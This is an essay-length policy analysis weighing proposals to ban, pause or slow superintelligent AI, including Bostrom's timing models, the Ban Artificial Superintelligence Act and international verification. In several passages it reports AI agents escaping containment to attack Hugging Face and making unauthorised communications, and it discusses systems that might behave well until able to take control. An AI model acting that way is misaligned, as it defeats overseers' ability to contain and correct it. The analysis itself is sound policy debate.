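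Counting only people who are already alive largely removes the problem of Pascal's mugging, because it limits the stakes a mugger can claim. At the usual valuation of a life, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of losing them is worth $3,300.

Supporters of strong measures also reply that they aren't talking about tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, and worry that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would seem to justify draconian policies. But a 1 percent risk is ordinary, and people insure their houses against smaller ones. If the 1 percent figure is wrong, the problem is the estimate, and the comparison to Pascal's wager is irrelevant.

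The mugging problem can still arise with individual measures. Even if the total risk is 10 percent, a particular law might lower it by one part in a billion, which would be worth only $3.3 million. The law's supporters have to explain how it would prevent a catastrophe and give some evidence that it would work, because they can't use the 10 percent to justify it.

### The costs of waiting

The fourth premise compares extinction with costs that people can recover from, but somebody who dies during a delay doesn't recover. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the common comparison.

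His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it now increases life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true whenever $x$ is below about 97 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the calculation and still want a ban, since they think the risk is higher than that. The threshold also depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If it would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

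Bostrom then allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, $m_1$ the rate after it, and $r$ the rate at which research reduces the danger. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the remaining chance of catastrophe has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

He uses 2.5 percent for $m_0$ and 0.07 percent for $m_1$. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. They would wait a little over nine years if the risk started at 50 percent, and about eight months if it started at 20 percent.

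Those waits are probably too short, even on Bostrom's own terms. Spreading forty years of remaining life evenly gives a death rate of 2.5 percent a year from the first year. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are still fairly young. At that rate, the acceptable risk in the first few years falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

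His argument still shows that a long delay could do great harm. About 8 percent of the people now alive would die within ten years. If superintelligence would otherwise have saved them all, a ten-year halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by roughly eight percentage points to benefit existing people, which is eighty times the 0.1 point in the valuation above. If superintelligence did less for people's health, a smaller reduction would be enough.

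The calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compares the paper's viewpoint to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, says he wouldn't endorse this viewpoint all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the accelerationist position he sees in the paper "abhorrent". The surgery comparison also omits consent, since a patient chooses his own operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including children with eighty years ahead of them. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, and that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry.

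In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, since researchers can learn most from the actual system. So the harm from delay is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a short halt while researchers are learning quickly. Bostrom also warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during it and make progress more sudden when it ends.

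### Powers that could cause a catastrophe

Some measures could themselves do irreversible harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been useful or only somewhat harmful, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials, he suggests, governments might have been able to prevent disaster only by watching everyone all the time. He describes a device that everyone would wear around their neck, with cameras and microphones connected to monitoring stations.

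Bostrom presents this as something a vulnerable world might need, but acknowledges that such a system could support a totalitarian government, which might never fall if it had modern surveillance. He warned again in 2026 that the machinery for enforcing an AI pause could push the future toward totalitarianism, and that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. An exemption for national security could also move the most dangerous work into military laboratories, with less public oversight.

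The stakes argument has to count these outcomes too. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction by $a$ and raises the chance of permanent worldwide tyranny by $b$, and that such a tyranny would be a fraction $k$ as bad as extinction. Leaving its other costs aside, the measure is worthwhile only if

$$a > k \times b$$

If a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raises the risk of permanent tyranny by three, and tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the measure does more harm than good. The high stakes don't justify it, because they are high on both sides.

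Military enforcement raises the same problem. In his 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war, so his ranking follows if superintelligence is almost sure to kill everybody, but it looks much worse if the chance is a few percent. Shulman and Thornley expect a nuclear war between the United States and Russia to kill billions of people. If an attack on a data centre carried a 4 percent chance of a war that killed half of humanity, its expected death toll would be 2 percent of everyone alive. The attack would then have to lower the risk of extinction by more than two percentage points to save more people alive today than it killed.

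This objection applies to certain powers, not to strong measures in general. Enforcing a ban on very large training runs would mean inspecting data centres, which doesn't require anyone to wear a camera. The danger would grow if training became cheap enough to do at home.

### Why the slogan claims too much

Good Morning America's *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "you really want to try all the things you can" to prevent extinction. That is a sensible reason to write a book, but the four premises don't support the much stronger claim that "no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake."

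As in the choice between licensing and a halt, high stakes favour the heavier measure only to the extent that it lowers the risk further. If both measures lower the risk by the same amount, the stakes give no reason to choose the heavier one. If the heavier one lowers it slightly more, high stakes can justify a much heavier burden. But supporters of the argument have to show that further reduction, and they can't do so by pointing again to how terrible extinction would be.

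Some actions would be too extreme even if extinction were infinitely bad and any further reduction in its risk were worth any finite sacrifice. An action that slightly raised the risk, for example by making a nuclear war or a secret arms race more likely, would also be infinitely bad. People would also have to give up everything they enjoy for the smallest improvement in safety, which almost nobody who talks about the stakes accepts.

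Jones's model limits spending without any such extremes, even though everyone's life is at stake in it. In the main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, which leaves an extinction risk of 0.67 percent. Beyond that point, the added safety would be worth less than the money spent on it. If the initial risk is 2 percent, the best share rises to 23.2 percent, a huge but still limited sacrifice.

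The argument from the stakes can justify a measure as heavy as a worldwide ban if lighter measures would leave too much risk and the ban would reduce that risk. It can't justify making the ban harsher than necessary, extending it to harmless software, or keeping it after the danger has passed.

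## When only a sweeping measure could work

Supporters of sweeping measures have to explain why narrow rules would leave too much risk even if legislators wrote them well and companies obeyed them. They usually give three reasons. A single developer outside the rules might cause a disaster. Dangerous abilities become cheaper to build each year, so rules for a few rich companies cover a shrinking share of those who could build them. And some disasters might leave nobody able to correct the rules afterwards.

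These reasons are more convincing for some dangers than for others. Biological weapons differ from recursive self-improvement, for example, because a model can't release a plague without a person's help, while a system that escapes its developer's control might not need anyone's.

### How narrow rules could fail

If ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, a rule that makes five of them perfectly safe cuts the total risk from about 18 percent to about 10 percent. A rule with large gaps can therefore still be well worth having. But such a rule fails if any developer it doesn't cover is almost certain to cause the catastrophe. Even a rule covering nine of the ten developers would then only delay it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect roughly this situation with superintelligence.

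A single developer not covered by regulation could do a lot of harm by publishing a model that can help amateurs make biological weapons, since anyone could download it. But an amateur would still need DNA, equipment and months of laboratory work, and governments can regulate those too. For example, they can require DNA synthesis companies to check their customers and the sequences they order.

Developers can also remove much of the dangerous knowledge from a model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering didn't harm the models' other abilities, and 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge failed to do so. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were far smaller than frontier models. Even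 so, the experiment suggests that a narrow rule about biology could leave almost everything else a model does unaffected.

The ability to do AI research is much harder to remove, because it consists largely of the programming and reasoning that customers pay for. But very few developers have the models and chips to start recursive self-improvement. A rule for a handful of companies could cover nearly all of those developers within one country, though it would have to apply in other countries as well.

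Falling costs weaken any rule of this kind. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly half a million dollars and perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year of continuous use at 40 percent of top speed. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today needs about 500 times as many. At the slowest published estimate of progress in algorithms, threefold a year, the requirement would fall to what these chips can perform in a year in a little under six years. At the fastest, sixtyfold a year, this would take about eighteen months. Progress may be even slower for small developers, since some of the biggest improvements help mainly at large scale.

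This is a serious problem for rules about biological weapons, because the amount of help an amateur needs to become dangerous stays about the same while more people can build a model that provides it. A narrow rule would still gain time for better screening and vaccines. Falling costs matter less at first for rules about self-improvement, since the developers with the most compute will probably get there first. When smaller developers follow, the risk depends on whether the leaders' systems, if they are safe, can defend against the newcomers' unsafe ones. People who doubt that this defense would work have a reason to support limits on all developers.

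The dangers differ most in whether people could recover from a failure. An engineered pandemic could kill an enormous number of people, but governments would very probably survive and could change the law, though they couldn't recall a published model. If an AI system took complete control, nobody would be left who could change anything.

A narrow rule can still be adequate for loss of control if smaller failures come first. If they are twenty times as common as fatal ones, the chance that the first failure is fatal is only 1 in 21. The attack on Hugging Face was one of these smaller failures, and OpenAI tightened its security afterwards. However, those agents had no chance of taking over anything important. A more capable system might behave well until it was able to take control, so earlier incidents would reveal less about it. Improving rules after each accident makes sense while AI systems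 are too weak to win a conflict with people, but it becomes a gamble once they could win, and nobody knows how to tell in advance when that will be.

The case for a sweeping measure is therefore mostly about loss of control. For biological weapons, a combination of narrower rules could plausibly be enough.

### What supporters want to forbid

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The statement is short enough that people who agree on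 little else could sign it, but it doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would enforce the ban until then.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed enforcement a month later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, forbid further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ operations, and monitor runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using today's models.

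The chip limit supports the training limit, because a hidden cluster just below the chip limit would need about five years of continuous running to reach 10²⁴ operations. But better algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of operations, so the draft also forbids research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban makes the draft much broader than a rule about data centres, because it would restrict what computer scientists could study and publish. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it in 2025, but they concede that new methods could weaken it and that the political will didn't exist.

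Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, would set much looser limits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would leave room for powerful systems that lack one of the three. In Chapter 8, he separates developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from those they must manage. He wants definitions of prohibited work to be "as crisp as possible", but accepts that managing powerful general systems will involve many grey areas.

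Aguirre would enforce his limits through the chips themselves, which he compares to enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Manufacturers could build in features that reveal a chip's location, or that limit cluster sizes by letting it connect only to approved chips. A chip could also stop working after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renewed its licence, or run a model only up to a certain speed. Many phones already use similar hardware to block unapproved operating systems. This would be one of the least burdensome ways to enforce a ban for ordinary computer users, because their machines would not need such controls. But whoever controlled the licences could switch off much of the world's advanced computing. The controls would also do little about the many chips already sold without them.

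### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and introduced the bill on 23 September. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban outright. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI and ban certain traits that could lead to superintelligence.

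The definition of superintelligence changed during those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the announcement, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at most things. If he was right, the summary's definition covered a product people could already buy. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. That definition is narrower, but still much broader than the Future of Life Institute's, which requires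 a system to surpass everybody at nearly everything.

The other part of the definition covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. That is closer to the actual danger but would be very hard to test for, because no developer could safely run an experiment to find out whether a model could do either.

According to Stan, the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a threshold that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already exceeded in 2024. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit their plans before starting development.

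The condition for ending the pause is risky. Even the EPA, an established agency, has missed legal deadlines partly because of poor workforce planning. A Congress that refused to fund the Department of Artificial Intelligence could also extend the pause for years without voting for it. A fixed end date would make the pause more clearly temporary, because Congress would have to vote to renew it.

Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. However, the ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could affect far more systems than the pause. In November 2026, Del Schlangen reported in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include the abilities to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get round restrictions and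 hack into computers. Roll Call mentions the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Under the text Schlangen describes, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, and a company couldn't use one internally.

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. His best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Doubling the pace may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill would also ban a system that merely automates it.

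This argument is a convincing reading of the text. The deception trait may be even broader than the research trait, since almost any chatbot can write a lie when asked for a short story about a swindler. Because the ban covers possession, it could apply to a student who had downloaded an open-weight model. In June 2026 the government made one company withdraw two models for less than three weeks, and many bystanders lost a useful tool. This provision could remove every leading model for as long as the law lasted.

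Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Covering recklessness makes sense in principle, because hardly anyone would lose control of an AI system on purpose. But it is much harder to defend when the law is so vague that an engineer can't tell whether a model is illegal.

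He also complains more generally that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This complaint is weaker, because governments restrict smallpox samples and weapons-grade uranium for what they could do, too. The better objection is that software that can help with research has far more ordinary uses than smallpox samples.

### The case the sponsors make

Sanders and Casar argue that the companies have given the public enough reason to stop them. Roll Call quotes Sanders as saying that if industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The sponsors cite the attack on Hugging Face. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) mentions a later Reuters report that investigators had found unauthorised communications by OpenAI's agents on more than ten other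 websites. Casar says that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and that no other industry is allowed to base safety rules on its own tolerance for risk.

Some people who build these systems agree with them. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, as warning that superintelligence could turn out either excellent or disastrous and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks current development will most likely end in existential catastrophe. These employees risk their jobs by supporting a ban, so it is hard to dismiss them as self-interested. But a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

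This is a good case for binding rules and for outside control of the most advanced work, but a weaker one for the specific ban. The attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI failed to contain its agents during a test, and stricter containment would address that failure more directly than a ban on possessing models that can deceive. To justify the ban, its sponsors must also show that containment will stop working as models improve. That may be true, but one incident with badly isolated agents can't establish it.

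Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for stricter regulation of AI, objected in September 2026 to making such a ban permanent and unilateral. A permanent ban would continue even if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, whereas the Future of Life Institute's version would end if scientists and the public were satisfied. Congress can repeal any statute, so "permanent" means that the bill sets no conditions for ending the ban. Supporters would give up little by adding conditions, unless they believe nobody should ever build superintelligence.

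A unilateral ban would bind American developers while others continued. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American restrictions wouldn't depend on them. The Montreal Protocol handled this problem by taking effect only after countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. A ban on superintelligence could similarly take effect once the countries with most of the world's advanced chips had joined, and stricter domestic rules could apply until then.

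### Can better drafting cure the breadth?

Some of the Act's breadth looks like a mistake that Congress could fix. Congress could exempt people who merely possess a published model, drop the deception trait, or require that a model show a trait reliably in a standard test. It could also ban only systems with several of the traits, much as Aguirre focuses on the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Suppose each of the six traits appears in half of all harmless frontier models, independently of the others. A ban on models with any one trait would catch 98 percent of those harmless models. Banning only models with all six would reduce that to less than 2 percent, but it would also allow a dangerous model that has five.

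Even a well-drafted ban on precursors to superintelligence will include some systems that aren't superintelligent, because a precursor is useful as a warning only if it appears before superintelligence does. Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with a version of this defence. He argues that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that by the time anybody can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

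Yampolskiy is right about the need to act early, but acting early doesn't require a ban at the first sign of a trait. A precursor could trigger a review, closer monitoring or a temporary halt to further training. The sponsors' own materials suggest a similar approach. Under their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Stan reports that a separate summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. If the law worked that way throughout, a company whose model could help with weapons would have to remove that ability, but its customers could keep using the rest of the model.

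This approach works less well for automated research, because the dangerous ability is hard to separate from the useful one. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract Republican votes. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger Act, which according to Schlangen mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill could restrict how developers use models instead of what models are able to do. For example, it might forbid developers from letting AI agents design and train a successor unless people had approved each major step, but still allow the same agents to write software for customers. Inspectors would have to monitor what happens inside a few companies, which is difficult, but they wouldn't have to monitor millions of users.

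Anyone who thinks today's frontier models are already too close to disaster would see the Act's breadth as its purpose. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. If he thinks today's models are already that close, the Act's ban on existing systems does not count against it. But he would then have to openly defend withdrawing those systems, and Casar's assurance that most AI would continue would be harder to believe.

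### Rival states

Opponents of a ban often say that China would continue if the United States stopped. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* relays the charge that a ban would be "unilateral disarmament" and unenforceable, since the United States can't outlaw computation any more than it can outlaw mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is exaggerated, because frontier AI, unlike proving a theorem, can require a billion dollars' worth of chips. But the point about rivals is a strong objection to a ban in only one country.

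If the best foreign developer is a year behind and keeps up its pace, an American ban delays superintelligence by about a year. The delay could be longer if foreign developers depend on copying American models, or shorter if researchers and investment move abroad. Aguirre acknowledges that companies can generally get around a local prohibition by moving, which is why he puts most prohibited work in the category that needs international agreement.

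Whether rivals would agree depends on what their leaders think superintelligence would do for them. Let $W$ be what a leader thinks the country would gain by building superintelligence successfully, compared with a world in which every country has stopped. Let $L$ be the loss if it kills everyone, and $d$ the probability that it does. Even if sure of winning the race, the leader should prefer that everybody stop if

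$$d > \frac{W}{W + L}$$

A leader who considers the loss ten times as large as the gain should prefer a general halt once the risk is above about 9 percent. A leader who puts the risk at 2 percent would prefer to race unless the loss seemed at least 49 times as large as the gain. Better evidence about the danger could therefore do more than threats to bring about an agreement. Aguirre's proposal assumes that people have come to see this kind of AI as taking power from its makers.

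In September 2026, President Trump was at least as much of an obstacle to an international agreement as China was. He told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He spoke in the week of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, while Sanders was urging the two leaders to agree on limits. Forkast reports that all the G20's members, including China, had just endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. Those governments would have to change their minds before they accepted an agreement with its own inspectors. They might do so after a serious accident, but depending on one is a weakness in the plan.

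Some politicians want a smaller first step. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Such an agreement would do much less than a ban, but it would let each side learn how well inspections work before its security depended on them.

### Can anyone verify compliance?

Even leaders who prefer a general halt will keep to it only if they think others are doing the same. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a bad precedent, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Nuclear arms treaties worked better, partly because missiles and their silos were large enough for the two sides to count.

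Frontier training runs are more like silos. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs around 140 megawatts of power, enough for a small city, and satellites can photograph it being built. A cluster of sixteen H100s uses about as much power as three home chargers for electric cars, so inspectors would have little hope of finding it by its electricity use. By the median estimate, smugglers may have brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, enough for 8,750 such clusters. A government joining the agreement would have to declare chips that it might be unable to find.

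Inspectors also need to know what a declared data centre is doing. No independent technical method can yet confirm how much compute a training run used, so at first they would have to rely on records, visits and limits on the connections between chips. A secret research programme would be even harder to detect, because a few researchers can develop a better algorithm with modest equipment.

A halt on very large training runs looks reasonably verifiable now, if governments allowed inspections. Verification will get harder as algorithms improve and smaller clusters become enough to train models with dangerous abilities. This weakens the case for relying on a permanent ban, but it also gives supporters a reason to act soon, since an agreement that inspectors could check today might be impossible to check in ten years.

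A government can also accept less thorough verification. If small-scale cheating can't produce superintelligence before somebody notices, inspectors can miss some clusters as long as they find violations early enough to respond. A larger gap between the legal limit and the dangerous level gives them more time. This is the best argument for a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, even though training runs of that size are almost certainly harmless. But the extra margin burdens people who train harmless models. More reliable inspections would allow a higher limit, which would burden fewer of them.

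### Strengthening society's defences

Governments could leave AI development fairly free and make society harder to hurt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they favour reforming institutions over remaking the world or keeping the status quo.

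Resilience has a big advantage over any rule for developers, because it protects people no matter who builds the dangerous model or where. Protective masks work just as well against a virus designed with a Chinese model as against one designed with an American model. Wastewater monitoring, faster vaccine production and quicker repair of software flaws would be useful even if AI never caused a catastrophe, because they also help against natural pandemics and ordinary criminals. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, but nobody would have to give up a product or a line of research.

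Under the minimum burden principle, governments should therefore prefer resilience wherever it would be enough. Together with DNA screening and safeguards on models, it could remove much of the risk from biological weapons. But it may fail against an unusually fast or deadly pathogen, and governments have been slow to pay for such defences even after Covid-19. A regulator can't refuse to act against a dangerous model just because better vaccines may exist one day.

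Resilience helps against loss of control when the AI systems involved have limited ability. Operators can isolate power grids from the internet, and data centres can prepare to cut off a group of agents quickly. These measures might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face much sooner. They would do little against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which could find weaknesses faster than people could repair them. The disagreement therefore depends on how far and how fast AI can outgrow human institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that slow organisations delay many of AI's effects, but an AI system can attack a bank whether or not the bank has reorganised.

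### Slowing down instead of stopping

A slower pace of development would burden people less than a halt, and would give governments time to build defences and researchers time to study each new model. Amodei's proposed speed limit is one version. Lorica is wary of most new regulation but thinks short delays for safety testing are a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies release a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own research, because public use might not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's training systems.

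Slowing AI development can lower the risk of each step, but a halt limits how many steps are taken. Suppose ten steps remain, each with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at the current pace. The total risk is about 18 percent. If moving more slowly lets developers halve the risk of each step, the total falls to just under 10 percent, and society still gets the benefits of all ten. A halt after two steps at the current pace would leave a total risk of about 4 percent, but society would lose the benefits of the other eight. If nobody can use the extra time to make AI safer, moving slowly only postpones the same risk. And if the next step is likely to be fatal even at a very slow pace, development would have to stop before that step.

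A slowdown can also be harder to verify than a halt. Inspectors enforcing a halt have to check that nobody is doing large training runs, but a limit on how much each model may improve on the last requires a measure of ability that rival governments both trust. A halt might therefore work between rivals where a slowdown would fail, even though it is the heavier measure.

Governments could avoid this problem with a cap on training compute that rises on a fixed schedule. The compute used for the largest models now grows about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. If the cap doubled every year, the same increase would take more than six and a half years. Inspectors would do the same work as under a halt, but the limit they enforce would change each year. AI capabilities would slow much less than compute, because algorithms would keep improving. If algorithms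 improved threefold a year with or without the cap, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would take about 2.6 years with the cap, compared with 1.7 without it.

A halt has a similar weakness when it ends. After two years of threefold annual improvement, the chips that existed at the start could do the work of nine times as many. If governments lifted the halt all at once, developers could jump suddenly to models that nobody had studied. A halt should therefore end with a gradually rising cap. A country that started with a rising cap could also stop raising it whenever tests or incidents gave good reason, without first negotiating a new system of inspections.
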